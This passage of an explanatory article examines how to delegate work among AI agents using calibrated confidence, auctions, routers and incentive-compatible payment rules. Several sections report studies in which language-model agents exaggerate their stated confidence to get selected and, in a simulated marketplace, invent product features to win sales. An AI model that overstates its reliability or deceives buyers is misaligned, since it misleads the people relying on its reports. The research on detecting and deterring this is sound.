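Recalibration solves this version of the problem. These reports are unbiased but not calibrated, since the agents succeed at 60% of the tasks they rate 0.8 and 60% of the tasks they rate 0.4. A correction fitted to their records would change both numbers to 0.6.

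Even when every agent is calibrated, the highest stated confidence can overstate the chance of success if the agents are unsure about the same thing. Suppose a job is equally likely to be easy, giving either of two agents a 0.9 chance of success, or hard, giving either a 0.3 chance. Each agent judges the difficulty independently and is right three times in four. A calibrated agent that thinks the job is easy should state 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, and one that thinks it is hard should state 0.45. If one states 0.75 and the other 0.45, their judgments cancel out and the true chance is 0.6. If the highest bid wins, jobs with a winning bid of 0.75 succeed 71% of the time with two bidders and 64% with five.

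The engineer can allow for this by treating the losing bids as evidence about the job, or by fitting her correction only to jobs that an agent won. With the second method, she has to refit the correction when the number of bidders changes. She also gets no data on an agent that never wins, so an underconfident agent like GPT-5.2 could go without jobs indefinitely. Occasionally giving such agents a job despite a low bid would show whether their stated confidence should be raised.

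### An auction with corrected bids

*Agora* describes a system that recalibrates confidence before comparing bids. It works in six steps:

1. A planner splits a question into at most four parts and merges those that are closely linked.
2. The system asks every candidate agent for its confidence that it can do a given part, as a single number between 0 and 1.
3. It finds the most similar group of tasks in a large collection of public benchmarks and applies a recalibration formula fitted to that group. It then sorts the result into a bin and replaces it with that bin's success rate.
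4. If something can check the answers, such as a set of unit tests, a second formula of the same kind adjusts itself after each result. Otherwise the system skips this step.
5. It subtracts a penalty for cost from the corrected confidence to get the bid.
6. The agent with the highest bid does the work.

The formula for the bid is

```
bid = p^γ − k·C
```

Here p is the corrected confidence and C is a number between 0 and 1 that combines price and speed. The weight k sets how much C matters. If γ is 1, the formula is the engineer's pV − c divided by V, with k·C replacing c/V. A smaller γ shrinks differences between high probabilities. With γ = 0.5, for example, the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

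The system departs from her rule in two ways. It always awards the work to some agent, even if none is likely to succeed. And C uses an agent's price per token, so an agent that needs ten times as many tokens looks no more expensive. Asking agents how many tokens they expect to use wouldn't fix this, because the models Fradkin and Krishnan tested greatly underestimated their use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per repair on average and used about 56,000.

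*Agora* compares the auction, with and without recalibration, to a single strong model on five benchmarks. Cost had so little weight that it only broke ties.

| Benchmark | Content | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | contest mathematics | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
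| SPIQA | questions about research papers | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision | mathematics with images | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than the single model on four of the five when it used raw confidence, but better on all five when it used corrected confidence, though the size of the gain varied widely. The corrections were large. For grok-4-1, for example, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.222 to 0.023.

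Several of the gains are weaker than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 90.0 and 93.3 is one problem, and the single model's score comes from another organisation's evaluation. The 0.2-point gain on SciCode is negligible. *Agora* attributes the small size of this gain to a correction fitted on competitive programming, which differs from scientific code.

On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into parts raised the score from 68.1 to 70.0 before any auction took place. The final score of 71.9 also depends on the fourth step, which used the true answers as feedback. Without this feedback the score was 70.7, so an auction without it would have added only 0.7 points to the 70.0, less than the standard error of about one point for a score on 2,000 questions.

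SPIQA provides the best evidence because its questions were already divided into finding the right figure and reasoning about it. Grok found the right figure 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen reasoned better. The auction gave Grok 81% of the searches and gave Qwen about a third of the reasoning, mostly the harder cases. A fixed rule that sent all searches to Grok and all reasoning to Qwen might have produced much of the gain without using either model's stated confidence. Each test had only two competing models, so the results don't show how well the correction works with many bidders, where the selection effect is stronger.

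### Choosing an agent without asking it

The engineer could ignore the confidence that agents state and go by their records. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes sorting requests into 30 types and sending each one to the model that people have most often preferred for that type. If people often judged two models' answers to be equally good, a second model may check the work. Gu showed that the type of request helps predict which answer people prefer, but did not test whether the scheme improves the work.

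A learned router makes finer predictions by reading the task and estimating which model will get it right, based on how the models did on earlier tasks. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. On average, the best five methods were only 0.22 percentage points apart. The best were still 11 to 29 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a correct model whenever there is one. A simple method that picks the model that did best on similar past questions was among the leaders on every set. Using about 13 times as much training data, together with larger and better-adapted text models, added only 1.24 points.

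Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are good in general. On questions that few models can answer, the routers kept choosing the models with the best overall results, though other models often gave the correct answers. These questions were a minority in every set but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) also reports that several recent routers, including commercial ones, failed to beat a simple baseline reliably. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives average scores from that benchmark: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for the oracle. Picking the best model for each dataset with hindsight would have scored 73.1, so the best router already had most of the gain that a record for each type of task can offer. The remaining 18.5 points between that score and the oracle's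 depend on differences between questions of the same type, and an agent's own estimate is useful only if it reflects those differences.

### When asking adds information

Suppose Y has a competitor, Z, that also charges $20 and succeeds at 70% of jobs. Based only on their records, the engineer expects to make $50 per job with either. If both agents always state 0.7, she gains nothing by asking them. If each knew in advance which jobs it would complete, and their failures were independent, at least one could do 91% of the jobs. She would earn $80 on each of those and spend nothing on the rest, for an average of $72.80. If both could do the same jobs, she would average $56, because she would save only the fees for jobs that neither could do. Fradkin and Krishnan use a similar model to argue that bids are worth collecting only when they contain information that the delegator lacks.

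Of the six models tested, only the two Claude models did better than a constant forecast. When each model received a summary of its own past results and overconfidence, average ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but average Brier skill was still slightly negative.

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete for 50 repairs. The market solved 29 in one run and 23 in a second under nominally the same conditions. They attribute the drop mainly to Gemini's high bids crowding out better workers. Assignment by a central model solved 27, and a market whose bidders saw their past records solved 28. These differences are no larger than the gap between the market's two runs, so the experiment doesn't show which method is best. Better tools made a bigger difference, raising the number of repairs GPT-5.2 solved alone from 24 with the market's limited tools to 37.

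Training can make an agent's judgment of itself more useful. In *DiSRouter*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) arranged five Qwen2.5 models from smallest to largest and trained each to either answer a question or reply "I don't know", which passes the question to the next model. As in the scoring rule Moon tested, a model earned a fixed fraction of a point for passing, and that fraction set how sure it had to be before it answered. When set to balance accuracy and cost equally, the system answered 77% of questions correctly, matching the best external router they tested at about 30% lower cost.

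They also tested how well different methods predicted whether the seven-billion-parameter model would answer correctly. The model's own choice to answer or pass was right 80% of the time. A separate model of similar size, trained to make the same prediction, was right 71% of the time, and a much smaller one 56%.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage. After training, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own. But these models could see the answer as well as the question. Another model may be able to judge a visible answer as well as the model that wrote it, while an agent that hasn't started the work may know something about its own abilities that isn't in the task description. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also trained their models differently.

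A delegator can also ask agents for a plan instead of a number. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent bids with a short plan. All the agents, including the one that wrote it, rate the plan from 0 to 5. The system combines these ratings with a measure of how varied the plan's wording is, then subtracts an estimated cost based on the plan's length and the agent's price. Cheaper agents that lose can revise their plans after seeing winning and losing plans from similar past tasks.

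The agents were four Qwen3 models of different sizes. On research questions, the system succeeded at 67.3% of tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, and cost 42% less. On coding, it succeeded at 61.1%, compared with 58.4%, and cost 25% less. Three routers that read only the task description did no better than the largest model on either kind of task. A plan shows how an agent intends to approach the job, which neither its record nor the task description reveals. The winner also works from its plan, so some of the improvement may come from better planning rather than a better choice of agent.

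The engineer can check whether her agents' estimates are worth asking for. She fits one forecast to their records alone and another to their records and estimates, then compares the two on later jobs. If the second doesn't have a better Brier score, she can stop asking for estimates.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent that wins a job may delegate parts of it. Mittal gives the example of a contract review in which one agent extracts the obligations, a second summarises clauses for the first, and a third resolves cross-references for the second. If each is right 85% of the time and their failures are independent, the final result is right about 61% of the time (0.85³).

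The first agent should therefore bid 0.61 for the whole job, not the 0.85 for its own part. If the job is worth $100 and the three agents charge $5 each, the engineer can expect about $46 from the chain, slightly less than the $50 she can expect from Y alone. With a fourth step at 0.85, the chance of success would fall to 0.52. *Agora* limits its plans to four parts because longer ones were more likely to fail in this way.

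Choosing the agent for each step by its stated confidence makes the estimate for the whole chain even less reliable. In the example where two agents with a true 0.6 chance of success compete, the winner states 0.7 on average. A chain of three such steps would appear to have a 34% chance of success, but the real chance is 22%.

The 0.85 also has to refer to jobs where the agent receives correct input. Suppose 10% of an agent's past jobs began with a mistake by the previous agent, and it failed all of them. If it succeeded at 85% of its jobs overall, it succeeded at 94% of those with correct input. The delegator should multiply by 0.94, because using 0.85 would count the previous agent's mistakes twice.

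The chain's chance of success also depends on how much the agents' failures overlap, as it does with the steps of a single agent's task. Here it can range from 55% to 85%. Mittal expects agents with similar training to fail on the same inputs. Suppose all three misread the same 10% of contracts and their other failures are independent. Each is then right on 94.4% of the remaining contracts, and the chain succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.944³, or about 76%.

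Shared failures make the chain more reliable than the simple product suggests, but they also make checking less useful. Suppose another agent checks each step and catches half the errors, which the worker then corrects. If all failures are independent, the chain's success rate rises from 61% to 79%. If the checker misreads the same 10% of contracts as the other agents, it can catch errors only in the other 90%, and the rate rises from 76% to 83%. For the misread contracts, the engineer needs a checker that is unlikely to make the same mistake, such as a lawyer or an agent with different training.

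## What happens when an agent gains by overstating its confidence?

The engineer has so far assumed that each bid states what the agent believes. But an agent's owner usually earns more when the agent wins more work, and nothing so far penalizes the agent for stating a higher number. Suppose she gives each job to the agent that states the highest chance of success, and pays it a fixed fee if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent with negligible running costs loses nothing by failing, so it does best to claim certainty. Its competitors do the same, and she can't use the bids to judge which agent is most likely to succeed. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) introduces the problem with this case, and points out that when work costs the agents nothing, any rule that never takes money from them fails in the same way.

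An ordinary second-price auction doesn't help either. If every agent were sure to succeed and they differed only in cost, the engineer could hire the lowest bidder and pay it the second-lowest bid. The winner's bid wouldn't affect its pay, so it would have no reason to misstate its cost. If they differed in reliability instead, the equivalent rule would pay the winner the value of the job times the difference between its stated chance of success and the runner-up's. That payment rises with the winner's own claim, so every agent would again claim certainty.

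### Selling the job to the best bidder

Porter and colleagues make the payment depend on the outcome and on the best alternative. Each agent reports its chance of success p and its own cost c, and the job goes to the agent with the highest pV − c, where V is the value of the finished job. Let W be the highest pV − c among the other agents, or zero if none is positive. The winner covers its own costs and receives

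```
V − W   if it succeeds
−W      if it fails
```

In effect, the winner buys the job from the delegator for W and keeps whatever the job turns out to be worth. The paper's example has three agents and sets V at 210.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | 210p − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

If all three are honest, agent 3 wins. The best alternative is agent 2, so W is 110. Agent 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, and its expected profit is

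```
0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19
```

Now suppose agent 1 claims a chance of 1.0. It appears to be worth 210 − 30 = 180 and wins. The best alternative is now agent 3, so W is 129, and agent 1 receives 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails. It really succeeds half the time, so it expects

```
0.5 × 81 − 0.5 × 129 − 30 = −54
```

In general, the winner expects to gain pV − c − W, where p is its true chance of success and c is its true cost. What an agent reports about itself affects whether it wins but not this amount, and winning is profitable exactly when the agent is the best choice. The rule is therefore incentive compatible, meaning that each agent does best by reporting truthfully, and here this holds whatever the others report.

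The delegator earns W whether the job succeeds or fails. With honest bids she keeps 110. If agent 1 wins by exaggerating, she keeps 129, and agent 1 pays for the exaggeration. An agent that sincerely believes it can't fail pays in the same way. The rule moves the cost of overconfidence from the delegator to the agent's owner, who then has a reason to recalibrate the agent's stated confidence before bidding, though the rule doesn't improve the agent's own judgment of its abilities.

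The rule gives the agent no reason to state its chance precisely, though. Agent 3 wins with any stated chance above 170/210, or about 0.81, and its payment is the same throughout that range, so it loses nothing by stating 1.0 instead of 0.9. Overstating in this way doesn't affect who gets the job, but it makes the agent's record unreliable for a delegator who wants to recalibrate its numbers later.

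### Who can afford to fail?

Agent 3 has a 10% chance of losing 170, made up of the 110 it pays and the 60 it spent on the work. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the payments and fines may be very large. The delegator must also be able to collect what agents owe. If agent 1 can disappear instead of paying its 129, its false claim earns it an average of 0.5 × 81 − 30 = 10.5, and exaggeration is profitable again. On an open network, where anyone can register an agent, the delegator would have to take a deposit before work begins.

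Porter and colleagues note that the delegator can scale the payments down if she can verify the agent's costs afterwards. For example, she could refund the winner's actual costs and give it a tenth of the profit or loss it would otherwise have made. Agent 3 would then gain 4 if it succeeded and lose 17 if it failed, for an average profit of 1.9. Agent 1 would still lose by exaggerating, but only 5.4. The delegator would carry most of the risk of failure under this scheme. For an agent built on a commercial language model, the model provider's bill could be evidence of much of the cost.

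The rule also assumes that agents care only about their average profit. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, prove that in a more general setting, such outcome-based payments make honesty each agent's best policy when the others are honest if and only if the agents are neutral towards the risk of failure. A cautious owner of agent 3 might understate its chance of success to lose the auction, even though agent 3 is the best choice. Barkan and colleagues interpreted their models' choices in the contract experiment as risk-averse, so this assumption may not hold for language models.

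### Jobs that depend on each other

The guarantee breaks down when one agent can't start until another has finished. Porter and colleagues prove that no payment rule can then do all of the following:

- make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others report
- give every honest agent an expected profit of at least zero
- always choose the assignment with the highest expected value
- never leave the delegator with a loss

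The proof uses a job with two steps that is worth 5 to the delegator once both are done. Agent E can do the first step at a cost of 2 and the second at a cost of 1. Agent F claims it can do the first step at a cost of 1, but it is certain to fail. Based on these reports, the best plan is to give the first step to F and the second to E. F fails, so E never starts and earns nothing.

E gains by claiming that the first step would cost it nothing and the second 4. The cheapest plan then gives E both steps. The delegator has to pay E at least 4, so that an agent that really had those costs wouldn't lose money, but E spends only 3. She can't prevent the lie by compensating E when F fails, because agents that can't do the second step would then claim they could, just to collect the compensation, and she would have no finished work to pay them from.

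A small change to the rule makes honesty each agent's best policy as long as all the others are honest. The delegator can pay each agent according to which steps everyone actually completed, instead of using the other agents' stated chances. But in the contract review from the previous section, where each agent relies on the one before it, an agent that suspects an earlier one of exaggerating would still have a reason to misreport.

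The delegator may also have to pay more than the work is worth. Suppose a job worth $100 has two parts, each useless without the other. Only one agent can do the first part and only another agent can do the second, both at almost no cost. If either agent is missing, the job is worth nothing, so W is zero for both, and the rule pays each of them about $100.

### Asking others about the agent

A delegator may disagree with an honest agent about what counts as success. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) give the example of a film company that buys computer graphics from a supplier. The supplier honestly reports a high chance of success because it considers its images good enough for a feature film, but the film company disagrees. Ramchurn and colleagues propose asking every agent how reliable it thinks every other agent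 is, and combining these opinions with the delegator's own, usually as a weighted average.

But agents can then gain by criticising their competitors. For example, suppose two agents with no costs compete for a job worth 1, and the estimate for each agent is the average of both agents' opinions.

| | Opinion of agent 1 | Opinion of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Held by agent 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Held by agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
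| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should get the job. If agent 1 falsely claims that agent 2 has no chance of success, agent 2's average drops to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. A natural extension of Porter and colleagues' rule charges agent 1 the value of the best alternative, calculated without agent 1's own opinions. That alternative is agent 2, valued at its self-assessment of 0.6, so agent 1 expects a profit of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, whereas it would have earned nothing by being honest.

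Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by also paying the agents that don't get the job, according to whether the winner succeeds. In a version of the example where every opinion lies between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent receives 0.4 if the job succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. On average, each agent earns the winner's chance of success minus 0.6, so each earns most when the most reliable agent wins.

This protection costs money. If the winner has a 0.8 chance of success, the delegator pays the two agents an average of 0.4 in total, half of what she expects the job to be worth. If opinions could be as low as 0.3, then to be sure that neither agent expects a loss, she would have to pay each one 0.7 for a success and charge only 0.3 for a failure. If the winner's chance is still 0.8, she would then pay an average of 1.0 in total for a job worth 0.8 on average. Ramchurn and colleagues reduce these payments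 by making each agent's charge depend on what the others report. They also suggest that a delegator might do better to let some unreliable agents drop out.

### Why a scoring rule fails at a cutoff

A platform that selects agents by their stated confidence might also reward each agent according to its Brier score, hoping to get honest estimates more easily.

Suppose an agent believes that its chance is q, and the platform would select it if it stated q + d. Let b be the benefit of being selected and η the weight on the Brier score. Exaggerating by d costs the agent ηd² on average, as the earlier derivation showed, so exaggerating pays whenever

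```
b > ηd²
```

An agent gets the full benefit as soon as its stated confidence crosses the cutoff, but the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. If the benefit b is 1, the penalty weight must be at least 25 to deter an agent that is 0.2 below the cutoff, and at least 400 to deter one that is 0.05 below. For any finite weight, agents close enough to the cutoff still gain by exaggerating.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived this condition in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* and then tested whether language models exaggerate. For each of 200 questions, six agents searched the web and stated how likely their contribution was to be relevant. The platform could use only two of the six contributions. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers kept each agent's contribution and initial confidence fixed and asked the same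 model for its final confidence under different payment rules. Because repeating a question can itself change the answer, they compared these final confidence levels with those from a repeat request that offered no incentive.

When the agents benefited only from being selected, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of those that had been below the cutoff crossed it. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that had been below the cutoff still crossed it. Since the platform selects only two of six agents, widespread exaggeration can't get them all selected and mostly makes their stated confidence less useful for choosing among them.

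The models crossed the cutoff in only half of the cases, which suggests restraint or poor calculation rather than an effective scoring rule. Selection was worth 1 in these experiments and the Brier score had a weight of 1, so by the formula an agent gains by crossing from any distance below 1. An agent that knew the cutoff and cared only about its payoff would always have crossed.

Agents with more accurate beliefs about themselves still have this incentive. In simulations where a program picked the most profitable report for each agent, DeepSeek had the most accurate beliefs. But under the plain Brier score, its reports differed most from its beliefs, by an average of 0.67, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the difference also depends on how far below the cutoff an agent starts.

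### A payment with four parts

Zhou and colleagues propose what they call the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. Each agent receives the following payment on top of any benefit from being selected:

```
payment = − benefit of being selected
          − loss to the other agents
          + value of the contribution, if relevant
          + η × (1 − squared error of the stated confidence)
```

The first line subtracts what the agent gained by being selected. The second is a charge for displacing other agents. It equals the best total value the others could have provided without the agent, minus the value they provide with it, both calculated from those other agents' stated confidence. The third is a payment for a contribution that the platform selects and that turns out to be relevant, and the fourth is a Brier score converted into a reward.

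Suppose two agents compete for one place, which is worth 1 to the agent that gets it, and a relevant contribution is also worth 1. One agent believes its chance of making a relevant contribution is 0.6, and its competitor states 0.7. If the first agent claims 0.8, it gets the place but worsens its expected Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04.

| Payment rule | Gain from stating 0.8 instead of 0.6 |
|---|---|
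| Brier score only | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 |
| Brier score, with the benefit taken back | −0.04 |
| All four parts | 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.04 = −0.14 |

When there is only one place, the second and third lines are equivalent to the rule by Porter and colleagues for a job worth 1 with no costs. The agent pays 0.7, the value of the best alternative, and receives 1 if its contribution is relevant. Adding the Brier score gives the agent a reason, missing from that rule, to state the exact number instead of any number high enough to win.

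Verifying every contribution would be expensive, so the platform checks a random share of them and scales up the last two lines to compensate. If it checks one in ten, it pays ten times as much for each one it checks. This keeps the average payment the same but increases the variance. At that rate, the variance was 15 times as high as with full checking in the web search task and 30 times as high in a second task, diagnosing database faults. The platform checked no contributions in more than half of the rounds.

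### Letting the agents look up the payoffs

Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each number they could report. The tool didn't mark the best option, and the agents still chose which number to report.

| Payment rule | Average distance from belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
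| Brier score, with the benefit taken back | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| All four parts | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the plain Brier score, more agents crossed the cutoff than in the experiment without the tool. Helping agents calculate seems to increase exaggeration under a flawed rule. Under the other two rules, the exaggeration almost disappeared.

The simpler of these two rules, which Zhou and colleagues credit to a 2011 paper by Boutilier, led to the honest selection more often than their own full rule, and the difference is statistically significant. They argue that the extra parts of the full rule help honesty survive small mistakes. In simulations with random errors in the calculated payoffs, agents changed the selection by mistake in 18.6% of cases under the simpler rule and 11.2% under the full one. Giving the Brier score eight times the weight brought the simpler rule close to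 the full one, but made payments larger and more variable. Language models picked the most profitable report 87% of the time under the full rule and 94% under the simpler one, so the evidence from real models doesn't clearly favour the full rule.

Both rules depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a market for jobs:

- The platform has to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent and be able to take it back. An agent that also gains a reference or a new client keeps that benefit.
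- The contributions already exist when the agents state their confidence. This is confidence in finished work, not in-advance confidence.
- The platform must be able to check contributions it turned down. It can do this with a web page, but an agent that loses the bidding for the authentication repair never produces a patch to check.
- The choice of what to check must not depend on what the agents reported.
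- Agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, and they don't collude.

A small error in the platform's figure for the benefit of selection often changes which agents are selected. When the true benefit differed from that figure by 5%, the simulated selection matched the one honest reports would produce in about 15% of cases under the simpler rule and 46.5% under the full rule. The example with one place shows why. If selection is worth 1 and the platform takes back only 0.95, an agent still gains 0.05 by crossing the cutoff. Under the simpler rule, any agent within 0.22 of the cutoff gains by exaggerating, because it loses only the square of the exaggeration, and 0.22² is just under 0.05. Under the full rule, the agent also loses the difference between its own chance and its competitor's, so it gains only if it is within about 0.05 of the cutoff.

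### What does a payment mean to a language model?

In these experiments, a payment was only a number in the prompt, which the model couldn't spend. The models still changed their reports when the description of the payoffs changed. They may have been pursuing the payoff, or they may have interpreted a prompt about the advantages of being selected as a request to get selected, and played that role. The lookup experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a model could pick the largest figure in a list for either reason.

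A model that follows a payment rule in an experiment only because it goes along with the prompt may ignore the rule once its owner tells it to win as much work as possible. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, give another reason not to rely on the theory alone. They had language models report preferences in simulated markets that match participants to places, such as school admissions. Under comparable rules, the models were truthful much more often than human subjects. But a rule under which honesty is provably the best policy did not always produce more honesty than one without that guarantee.

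A payment has a clearer meaning for the company that owns the agent. The company pays the fines, chooses the model and the prompt, and can use a formula to recalibrate the agent's stated confidence before sending the bid. A payment rule could therefore work even if money doesn't affect the model's behavior, provided the company can see that exaggeration costs it more than it earns. Payments can also affect the model directly if they are used as rewards in training. Damani and colleagues showed that a reward based on the Brier score makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. By the cutoff argument, adding a selection bonus to that reward would probably teach the model to exaggerate.

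### When nobody can be fined

Most delegators can't impose fines or demand deposits. They see an advertised skill and have to decide whether to trust it. Mittal argues that the result is a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's 1970 term for markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

Suppose a job is worth $100. Reliable agents succeed 90% of the time and cost $70 to run, because they use a better model and check their work. Unreliable agents succeed 40% of the time and cost $30. Half the agents are of each kind, and all claim to be reliable. A delegator who can't tell them apart expects a success rate of 65%, so she will pay at most $65. That price doesn't cover the reliable agents' costs, so they leave. Once she realises that only unreliable agents remain, she will pay at most $40. She would have paid a reliable agent $80 if she could have identified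 one.

An agent can overstate its confidence without anyone lying. Mittal's main concern is what he calls the "confident-wrong" agent, which sincerely reports a mistaken belief and returns a fluent but incorrect result. Its advertisement looks the same as a dishonest one, and an owner who doesn't know that the agent is unreliable has no reason to correct it.

Economists have proposed three remedies, and Mittal applies each to agents. The first is signalling, in which a good seller does something that a bad one can't easily copy. Mittal's capability descriptor is meant to be such a signal, because it includes evidence for the stated reliability.

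Under the second remedy, screening, the delegator tests agents with tasks whose answers she knows. If she gives each agent in the example five test jobs and requires at least four successes, a reliable agent passes 92% of the time and an unreliable one 9%. However, five software repairs are expensive and take a lot of work to set up, and the agent's owner can switch to a cheaper model after the test. To share the cost, many delegators can use a signed result from an independent tester who evaluates the agent once.

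The delegator then has to trust the tester. Mittal suggests that testers publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the evaluation, and put up a deposit they lose if a repeat shows they inflated the result. He concedes that a tester and an agent's owner could still profit from colluding for a while, and that some abilities are too expensive to test twice.

The third remedy is reputation. Each result affects how much work an agent gets later, so an exaggeration that wins one job can lose it many others. Mittal argues that agents have a reason to advertise honestly when keeping up a false claim costs more in total, through tests and lost future work, than it gains. In the example, an unreliable agent that passes for average can charge $65 instead of $40, so being found out has to cost it more than $25. An owner who can register the same agent under a new name loses almost nothing, so the argument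 holds only if agents keep their identities.

### Penalties based on complaints

A reputation system depends on information about failures, but a platform often learns of them only when customers complain. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation. They simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. The models often invented features, such as waterproofing. This was profitable because the four language models acting as buyers chose the listing with invented features at least 80% of the time.

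Instructions to be honest had little effect. The researchers tried six wordings while also telling the models to win at all costs, and 43% to 93% of the features the models added were still false. The only wording that made a large difference described a penalty to the seller's reputation, and it worked on just two of the four models.

The platform in the simulation never learns which claims are true. It sees each seller's complaint rate D and lowers the seller's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1, by

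```
c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)
```

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The threshold τ allows for satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. In the simulation about 5% of them did, and the platform ignored complaint rates up to 7.5%. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for sellers with a high reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully, so each complaint against them represents more harm. The platform can't measure this effect from complaints alone, so the value of λ depends on that assumption.

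Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no forgiveness and 96% under each of three standard reputation systems. The rule also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. However, a careful liar can avoid the penalty by staying just below the threshold. Models told to do this misjudged how much they could invent and went far over, but a program that calculated the right amount would escape the penalty. The rule fails completely when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones.

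The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but on its own it barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when a drop in reputation also triggered a note in the prompt to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. Compared with no penalty and a neutral note, combining the penalty with a version of this note that stayed in memory lowered the share of invented features by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the note didn't stay in memory, sellers started inventing features again once their reputation recovered.

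Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the note never mentions lying and sellers with nothing to lose kept lying. But those sellers never received the note. The researchers also report that when the note appeared in every round, even sellers whose reputation was safe became honest. The note therefore seems to have changed the models' behaviour, while the penalty mainly determined when the note appeared. An owner who wants to win sales has no obvious reason to add such a note until lost sales make it worthwhile.

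The study examined invented product features rather than stated confidence, and none of its models is recent. Its idea of forgiving a normal level of bad results still applies to stated confidence. An agent that honestly states a 0.3 chance of success should fail 70% of the time, so a platform that counts failures would punish it for taking hard jobs. The platform should instead penalise an agent for succeeding less often than it stated, with some allowance for bad luck.

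That allowance also protects small exaggerations. An agent that states 80% confidence in each of 25 jobs should succeed at 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the platform allows a shortfall of two standard deviations, it acts only when the agent succeeds at fewer than 16. An agent that really succeeds 70% of the time averages 17.5 successes, so the platform usually won't act. The agent's average shortfall doesn't exceed the allowance until it has done more than 64 jobs, and by then its owner may have replaced the model.

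## Does sharing confidence help a group of agents decide?

An agent that bids for work can gain by exaggerating, but agents with the same owner can pool what they know. Suppose the engineer has a plan for repairing the authentication service and asks two agents whether it will work. Beforehand, everyone considers success and failure equally likely. One agent reads the login code and gives the plan a 0.55 chance. The other reads the server logs and gives it 0.10. In a vote, one agent supports the plan and the other opposes it, so they cancel out. But the second agent's evidence is much stronger. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the engineer can combine them by converting each probability into odds and multiplying:

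```
0.55/0.45 = 1.222,   0.10/0.90 = 0.111
1.222 × 0.111 = 0.136
0.136/(1 + 0.136) = 0.12
```

The plan has only about a 12% chance of working, so she should drop it. "Independent" here means that once you know whether a plan works, one agent's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's.

Now suppose both agents state 0.70. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, a probability of 0.84. If both agents read the same log, the second adds no new evidence, and the probability stays at 0.70. The agents state the same numbers in both cases, so the engineer has to know what those numbers are based on before she can combine them.

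### Counting shared evidence once

Often the agents share some of their evidence. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, use an established rule that corrects for this. Let s be the probability based only on what all n agents know. If the rest of their evidence is independent, the combined probability p satisfies

```
logit(p) = logit(p₁) + ... + logit(pₙ) − (n − 1) · logit(s)
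```

In the engineer's example s was 0.5, so the last term was zero.

In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, the correction can reverse the group's conclusion. Three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. All of them see the result of an inspection, which is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection indicates a fault and all three sensors indicate none. Each agent combines the inspection with its own sensor, gets odds of 3 × 3/7 = 1.29, and states a 0.56 chance of a fault, so a vote would be unanimous for a fault. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives a probability of 0.68, because it counts the inspection three times. Removing the two extra copies gives odds of 1.29³/3² = 0.24, or a probability of 0.19, so together the agents have good evidence that there is no fault.

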